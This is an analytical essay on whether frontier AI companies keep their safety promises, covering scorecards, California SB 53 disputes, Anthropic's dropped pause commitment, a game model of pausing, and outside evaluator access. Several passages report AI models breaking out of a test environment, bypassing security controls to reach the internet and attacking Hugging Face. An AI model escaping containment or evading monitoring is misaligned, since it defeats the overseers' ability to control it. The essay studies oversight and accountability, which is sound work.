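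By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. Of the 16 companies Wang and colleagues scored, only these two got the point for sharing information with government. But an agreement to allow testing doesn't prove that the testing happened early enough to affect the release. To score this promise properly, an observer would need to know when the testers received each model, when the company released it, and whether the tested and released versions were the same.

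Timing matters for safety reports too, because outside researchers can challenge a report published with the model while customers are still deciding whether to use it. If the report comes two months later, many people will already depend on the model. Wang and colleagues gave the same point for any adequate report published by the end of 2024, however late it was. The Seoul commitments require companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but set no deadline for publishing the results. A better scorecard would record the number of days between each release and its report, and would count missing reports separately.

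### Independent grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, published the most recent broad comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. An independent panel of experts assessed the companies for the previous edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The table also shows whether each company signed the Seoul commitments.

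| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 grade for safety frameworks | Signed in Seoul or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | D− | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
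| Mistral AI | Not graded | F | F | Yes |

The four highest-scoring companies had all signed the Seoul commitments, but signing made little visible difference among the lower-scoring ones. On the index's scale, where an A is worth 4, Z.ai, which had signed, scored 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, which had not, scored 0.87. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code and came last, while Meta refused to sign the EU code and came fourth. The table includes only two non-signatories, too few to estimate the effect of signing, but the results are another reason not to rely on a signature.

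These grades measure safety in general, not whether companies kept their promises. DeepSeek could get an F without breaking a promise, because it hadn't made the Seoul commitments. Ten of the index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company that answers questions readily may get a better grade than an equally careful one that says little.

Scorecards that check companies only against their current policies have a different weakness, because a company can delete a promise before breaking it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments. An observer should keep dated copies of each policy and score each company decision against the version in force at the time.

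### Following a framework under California law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has turned some of these promises into legal duties. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they don't, they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

Each company decides what its framework promises, so a vague framework carries the least legal risk. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. That decision will largely determine whether anyone can prove a violation.

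The first public accusation depended on how an unclear policy was read. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that OpenAI's own policy, the Preparedness Framework, required a model with this rating to have safeguards in case it acted against its makers' intentions. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that this reading was wrong, but admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said it required the extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence that this one could.

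That reading has some basis, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out an attack by itself. But OpenAI explained it in the safety report released with the model. The explanation would have been more convincing if OpenAI had published it before it had a model to release.

The second accusation is simpler to check. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. The framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it would place each new model in one of three tiers for each danger. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety reports for OpenAI's next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6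 Astra in September.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had published evaluations under the older Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document described how its existing practices fitted the regulations. This reply is strong on cyberattacks, since OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber risk rating, but weaker on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess.

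The public reports contain no tiers, but outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's staff assigned them privately. If OpenAI promised in its framework to publish the tiers, as the Midas Project maintains, leaving them out was a breach even if staff had assigned them. If it promised only to assign them, the omission is much weaker evidence of a breach. The case is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI was careless about a promise only months old, but weak evidence of strategic intent, because OpenAI was publishing other results about the same models, some of them unflattering.

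A company can also publish everything the law requires and reveal very little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that after a separate California law required developers to disclose their training data, OpenAI posted a short document with statements such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." A scorecard that records only whether a company made a disclosure would give OpenAI credit for this document.

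Published claims may also be false. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that a developer could understate the risks of models it uses internally if no outsider can check. But it argues that companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later use their written reports against them. This only works if someone discovers the truth, which is much more likely if assessors have access inside the company.

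Even a company that follows its framework exactly may have a serious accident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack. State senator Scott Wiener thinks it was a mistake to settle for a narrower law than the vetoed SB 1047.

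In late September, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for information from OpenAI, as part of an investigation into incidents involving the company's models. The state sued in mid-November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on these claims. The case could force OpenAI to produce internal records, which would let outsiders compare what its staff did with what the company had published.

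## What companies do when a promise becomes costly

A company that promises to hold back dangerous models gives up nothing until it has such a model. Before then, it can gain trust by making the promise whether or not it means to keep it. An observer can tell sincere companies from insincere ones only later, when keeping the promise requires giving up more than the insincere ones are willing to.

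This test stops working if keeping the promise becomes too costly, because even a sincere company might abandon it if competitors would overtake the company while it waited. Anthropic made a version of this argument in February 2026, when it withdrew the best-known promise of this kind.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework of this type. The policy consisted of if-then promises. If a model passed a certain capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog.

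The policy did change Anthropic's conduct while the burden of following it was moderate. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) described the burden on its operations as reasonable.

But Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 standard that month. From 14 May, the standard no longer required security strong enough to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued in the changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters. That may be right, but when a company relaxes a standard in the month it has to meet it, people will reasonably ask whether it could have met the original.

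Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

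Anthropic also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. US politics had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, as the research organisation RAND had judged its own highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible".

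Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because a declaration could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work.

### What replaced the promise

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Pause development and deployment | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
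| Protecting models from theft by hostile states | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Make a case that the risks are acceptable | No such duty, and a higher threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public "roadmap" of specific but non-binding goals |
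| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Two of the new promises could still lead to a delay. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building what it calls a "highly capable" model, it will delay its work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, delaying its own work until it does. A third, weaker promise is to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at similar cost, but this won't necessarily delay anything.

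The roadmap's goals are easier to check than the old undefined standards, although Anthropic grades itself. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reports that it completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method that found at least as much as the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for ways around its weapons filters.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, both strengthening and weakening its commitments. In April it said it might pause even when none of the competitor promises applied. It also let its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, requires the company to disclose when it has removed material from a public report. But Anthropic now only has to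 show the complete version to 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could see it.

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research changed three times in less than five months. In February, a model met it by being able to compress two years of earlier progress into one. By July, overall progress had to be, among other things, both twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. Steady progress would no longer count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

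On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. This counts against any suspicion that it was making the threshold harder to reach so that it would never have to declare it met. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the company's research is heading.

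The declaration supports Anthropic's claim that it could be more candid once crossing a threshold no longer risked stopping its work. A critic would also expect the declaration, because Anthropic had already greatly reduced the consequences of crossing the threshold.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

The first version of Anthropic's old promise let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival heading for global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic let people think the promise was more binding than it was.

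Anthropic can't easily defend withdrawing the promise by citing the escape clause, because its own descriptions left the clause out and presented the promise as unconditional. Its summary of the October 2024 revision refers to a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In version 3.0 it wrote that the old policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

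Anthropic changed the policy in public, before it reached the levels at which the most expensive safeguards would have been due, which is different from secretly breaking a promise. But a promise is useful as a signal because breaking it would harm the company, and a company that can withdraw a promise when it might soon have to break it avoids most of that harm. Observers who had treated the promise as evidence of what Anthropic would do with a dangerous model had to discount it, and they have reason to discount the company's newer promises too.

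Williams and Freund, who were giving their own views rather than the Centre's, reacted negatively at first but became more favourable. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, at the risk of falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate the danger of its models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

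They still had several objections. Releasing a model in breach of the old promise would have caused a scandal, while a risk report in which the company calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies the release would attract much less attention. Other companies might copy the retreat without copying the new reports. And if the problem really is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation of all AI companies.

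That last objection seems the most useful because it turns the company's excuse into a prediction about its behaviour. A company that drops a promise only because its rivals won't make the same one should want a law that binds every company.

### A game between two companies

A simple game shows which acts can test the excuse. Two companies each decide whether to pause or continue, and the result for each depends on what the other does. The table gives invented payoffs for three types of company, with higher numbers being better for the company.

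| Outcome | Matching company | Tempted company | Obstructive company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Both continue | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| It continues alone | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| It pauses alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rival continues, every type gets 0 by pausing and at least 2 by continuing, so all three would drop a promise to pause. An observer who expected Anthropic's rivals to continue in February 2026 could not have worked out Anthropic's type from the withdrawal alone.

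If a rule binds everyone, either both companies pause or both continue. Matching and tempted companies prefer the rule because it raises their payoff from 2 to 4. An obstructive company opposes it because its payoff would fall from 4 to 2. Support for such a rule can therefore distinguish an obstructive company from the other two types.

A company's support for a rule is evidence of sincerity only if the rule could pass, and it is weaker evidence if a pause would protect that company's lead. Anthropic's record on the text of actual bills in 2026 was mixed.

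Matching and tempted companies behave differently only after the rival has paused. The matching company then pauses too, because it gets 4 by pausing and 3 by continuing alone, while the tempted company continues because it can get 5 that way.

The press has called this situation a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. That describes two tempted companies, which would both continue and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each if both paused. Two matching companies have an easier problem because neither wants to cheat, but each still needs to be confident that the other will pause.

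If a matching company thinks its rival will pause with probability p, it expects 4p from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from continuing. It should pause if

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3

A company could therefore sincerely want to pause if its rivals do, but continue because it thinks there is only a 60% chance that they will. The problem gets worse with more rivals. If the company has four, each with an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all four pause is about 66%, which is slightly too low for the company to pause if a single holdout would make the arrangement fail.

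A company can reasonably doubt its rivals when nobody can check what they are doing. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's view that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. The company said that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that the incentive to "defect quietly" is enormous.

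Many people in the industry also think the pressure is real. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders, but their signatures don't commit their employers to anything.

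Matching a rival's pause is good but not conclusive evidence of a company's type. Suppose the companies expect to face the same choice repeatedly, and a rival who is cheated will never pause again. Over two rounds, a tempted company gets 7 by cheating (5, then 2) but 8 by pausing both times. It may therefore pause for as long as it expects its rival to detect cheating. The temptation returns if cheating once could win the whole race, which is a serious possibility if AI can speed up its own development. A company gives much better evidence by keeping its word when it could secretly continue development, but outsiders need some form of inspection to know that it did.

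### Competitor clauses at other companies

A competitor clause lets a company relax a promise if its rivals don't match it. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic reversed the default in its clause. Under the old policy, the company began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals lacked similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals have strong ones or if it has a clear lead.

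The two versions could lead to much the same conduct if Anthropic knew what its rivals were doing, but they differ when it doesn't, which is most of the time. The old wording required Anthropic to keep the stronger safeguards until it could show that a rival was going ahead without them. The new wording allows it to go without them until it has "strong evidence" that all the relevant rivals have taken adequate precautions.

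Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default but may relax them if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

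Google DeepMind was vaguer in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the most serious risk levels depend on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta could argue that its own enabled nothing new.

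Of these clauses, OpenAI's is the easiest for an outsider to check, because the company has to announce when it uses the clause. Google could rely on its clause without pointing to a specific rival, and Meta could apply its comparison during an internal risk assessment that nobody else sees. An observer should give a conditional promise more weight if the company has said in advance what evidence would meet the condition and how the public would find out.

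In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its Astra model neared the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The timing was awkward because OpenAI could by then estimate what it stood to lose under each possible wording.

But OpenAI did not use the rewrite to avoid the Critical label. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach that level and needed stronger safeguards. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A company that wanted only to look careful could probably have done so with less overhead. Still, OpenAI might have had little choice, since its models had already broken out of a test environment that summer and another incident would have been very damaging.

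Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company published early guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to formalize them. OpenAI will face a harder test when it has a valuable training run ready to continue and the documentation isn't good enough.

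### The training delays of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in July, after its models attacked Hugging Face. It delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model bypassed security controls to reach the internet, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Almost any company would stop to repair its security after such a failure, so these pauses are weaker evidence of commitment than a pause without an incident would be. The September delay also didn't stop OpenAI from selling current models, since it released Astra that month.

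*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four largest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. All three types in the game could do this, because endorsing a slower pace doesn't commit anyone to pausing.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. He said no incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports his argument that six weeks is substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

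The company had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, according to the essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The transfers may be the best evidence of the three, because the company loses their work on new models until it moves them back.

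It is hard to say how much the delay cost Anthropic. The company had listed its shares only eleven days earlier, and they rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have welcomed a company that looked responsible, or they may have bought for unrelated reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Either way, an act that coincides with such a rise is weaker evidence of sacrifice than one that visibly hurts the company.

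Anthropic was also under pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI developer. Amodei claimed that the company's record vindicates its strategy. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, was unpersuaded, and replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

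Amodei's proposals for the law were much stricter than what Anthropic agreed to do alone. He suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic would try waiting 14 days. The game predicts this gap for both matching and tempted companies, which want a rule for everyone and avoid giving up too much alone. An obstructive company would have had no reason to propose the longer wait unless it was confident that Congress would ignore it.

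The delay did not restore the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, so Anthropic remains free to end them. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. If its competitors hold back in the meantime, Anthropic's next decision will be a fair test of whether it matches their restraint. If they use the six weeks to overtake it, a decision to resume training would be weak evidence either way.

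### What to record when a company revises its framework

Companies will keep revising their frameworks, and many revisions will be sensible. An observer can judge them more consistently by recording the same five facts about each one. The table lists these facts for Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause.

| What to record | What counts in the company's favour | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
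| Notice | It publishes the change early enough for outsiders to object | It published the policy on the day it took effect |
| Reasons | They are specific, and events could prove them wrong | It explained them at length, but the main one was a forecast about rivals |
| Timing | The change comes well before a threshold or product launch | It came before the costliest safeguards were due, and about eight months before Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met |
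| Safeguards in force | They stay as strong as before | Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened commitments about future ones |
| Return of the promise | It comes back when a stated condition is met | Partly: two of the new promises could require a delay, but Anthropic judges whether they apply |

Advance notice is the easiest of these for a company to provide. Anthropic's rule requires it to publish a new version on or before the date it takes effect, so it can comply without giving any warning. Even 30 days would let employees, customers and officials object while the company could still change its mind. A company facing an emergency might have to act faster, but Anthropic had said the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

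The timing of a revision needs the most careful interpretation, because a late change can be innocent. Companies learn most about a threshold as they approach it, and they may find that the original wording was poor. The direction of the change helps to distinguish a company that is correcting mistakes, which should sometimes make a rule stricter just before it applies, from one that is trying to escape an obligation, which will nearly always loosen it.

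A company's return to a promise is the hardest step to record, because nothing happens if everyone forgets the promise. Anthropic's list of promises that depend on competitors sets no date by which the company must check whether their conditions hold. An observer can ask whether they do each time Anthropic publishes a risk report, starting with whether it has a clear lead, since it now says it expects to double the pace of AI progress.

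## Outside inspection and penalties

Many promises in safety frameworks concern things that only a company's own staff can see, such as how carefully they tested a model or whether a training run stopped. An outside assessor could check these promises, and a company with something to hide might refuse. The chemical industry made outside checks compulsory in its Responsible Care programme from 2005, but researchers have found no clear sign that members' plants became cleaner or safer as a result.

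### What certification changed in the chemical industry

Before 2005, members of Responsible Care mostly assessed themselves. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report in an early draft of their study, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, that accredited auditing firms then began visiting each company's headquarters and plants to certify its system for managing safety and pollution. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

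The finished study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. The researchers compared the change in emissions at members' plants with the change at other chemical plants, a method known as difference in differences:

effect = (members after − members before) − (others after − others before)

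Suppose average emissions fell from 100 tons to 80 at members' plants and from 60 tons to 42 at the others. Members cut 20 tons and the others cut 18, so the method attributes only 2 tons of the members' cut to certification. It accounts for members' higher starting emissions and for any trend that affected the whole industry, but it assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without certification.

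On average, the researchers found no effect distinguishable from chance. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) used the same method on 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Both studies tried to correct for companies' reasons for joining the programme.

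The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified management systems instead of results. A company had to show that it set environmental goals and reviewed its progress, but it did not have to meet any particular emissions level, so an auditor could honestly certify a plant that polluted heavily. An AI audit that checks only whether a company follows its own safety guidelines, as the Illinois law requires, could have the same weakness if the guidelines are undemanding.

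Certification also came late. By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, so the law already required much of what the auditors examined.

The studies may also have missed a real improvement. The 2013 draft treats every member as certified from 2005, although some had two more years to complete their audits. Serious accidents were also rare, with between one and two a year for every 100 plants before certification. At that rate, the 10,315 yearly observations that Li and colleagues used would include fewer than 200 accidents, too few to detect a modest improvement.

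Audits of management systems have a better record elsewhere. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the chemical industry modelled its certification. Both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. One difference is that companies could choose whether to adopt ISO 14001, while members of Responsible Care had to accept certification or leave their trade association. Choosing to be inspected may therefore reveal something about a company, even if compulsory inspection changes little.

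### When accepting inspection is informative

Suppose inspection costs any company an amount *a* in staff time and the risk of leaks. A company that is breaking its promises must also worry about exposure. If *p* is the chance that the assessor exposes it and *L* is the loss that would follow, inspection costs that company *a* + *pL*. If being trusted is worth *B*, accepting inspection separates genuine from strategic companies when

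a < B < a + pL

To expose a company, the assessor has to see the relevant records, recognise the problem and be free to publish it, so the chance of exposure is the product of these three probabilities. The table uses invented figures, with *a* = 2, *B* = 10 and *L* = 40.

| Terms of inspection | Sees the records | Recognises the problem | Can publish it | Cost to a strategic company | Does it accept? |
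|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide access, free publication | 80% | 70% | 90% | 22.2 | No |
| Narrow access, free publication | 30% | 70% | 90% | 9.6 | Yes |
| Wide access, restricted publication | 80% | 70% | 30% | 8.7 | Yes |

A genuine company would accept all three arrangements, because each costs it only 2. A strategic company would accept the second and third, each of which has only one serious restriction. It could announce that it welcomes inspection and then negotiate to weaken a single term until the inspection was harmless. Officials should therefore pay more attention to the terms than to the announcement.

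Genuine companies also have secrets to protect. A company that could lose more than 10 from a leak would refuse even the best inspection in the table, so a request to withhold some details is not suspicious by itself.

### Nuclear plants and internet companies

How much a company loses from a bad inspection report depends on who reads it. US power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers from other power companies, inspect and rate each plant. The Institute keeps its reports confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums. The federal regulator also backs the Institute, and once shut a plant after receiving its assessment.

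Confidential inspection can therefore work if someone with power over the company sees the results. Confidentiality may even help, because engineers can admit mistakes without making them public. But nuclear companies had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Another serious accident could have threatened all of their plants, and they were mostly local monopolies that didn't compete for customers. An AI developer would be much less willing to let a rival's engineers examine its models.

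Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched the Global Network Initiative in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics to set principles for handling government demands to censor users or hand over their data. No regulator backed it. Accredited assessors examine a company's policies and how it handled particular cases. A board that includes the non-company members then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and improving over time.

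In January 2014, the board announced that all three founding companies had passed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had resigned three months earlier, after leaks revealed the extent of US government surveillance. It objected that the companies could not share crucial information about that surveillance with the other members. The companies may have been sincere, since the law required secrecy. But the assessors could not see some of the most important conduct, so a pass was weak evidence about that conduct.

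### Who chooses the assessor and who pays

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) defines embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

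Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). These ties are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, which says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate.

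Anthropic had conceded the problem when it announced the partnership, saying that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government but that neither existed yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators, including through funding. A proposal that took the choice of assessor away from companies would be better evidence of good faith than the admission, because Anthropic would be giving up something useful to it.

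Refusing payment removes one source of pressure but not all. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that is assessing OpenAI, takes no money for the work. But according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks. Those are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone, but an observer should still ask how many people OpenAI rejected and why.

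Personal ties can also compromise an assessor. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the critic SE Gyges argues that METR, the non-profit evaluator working at Anthropic, is not independent enough for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it.

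That is a serious objection to relying on METR alone. But in 2026 METR published two reviews that criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which is evidence against the suspicion that it protects the company.

### What assessors can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of the four arrangements that OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

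| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, at a level similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many past transcripts |
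| Publication | Its findings, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company can remove | Material in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | It can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages.

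OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. A company could sensibly start with a small trial, and OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. A good test of OpenAI's explanation will be whether that assessment happens and how much more access the assessors get.

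On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed an AI safety pilot. The restrictions might leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether its safeguards would detect this. If so, OpenAI could truthfully say it had accepted inspection while its most important safety claims remained unchecked.

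Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. The accord requires only that companies work with outside auditors or evaluators, so OpenAI may well have complied with it. An observer who judged the company against the accord alone would miss its retreat from Altman's promise.

The four assessors also provide less scrutiny than one might expect, because Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes this work but thinks it looks like contract work. It could make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little help in judging the company.

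Even with complete access, an assessor might not recognise a problem. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, has warned that testing a model without the software around it can miss what a complete AI agent would do. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A clean report from an honest assessor is therefore weaker evidence than a clean set of financial accounts.

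### Who decides what the public can read

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to keep some control over what assessors publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that negotiations over editorial restrictions continued until October. Anthropic acknowledged that reports from new evaluators would need its approval. OpenAI defended its right to remove confidential information. Anthropic therefore made a real concession in giving METR freedom from a veto, but it has not done the same for every evaluator.

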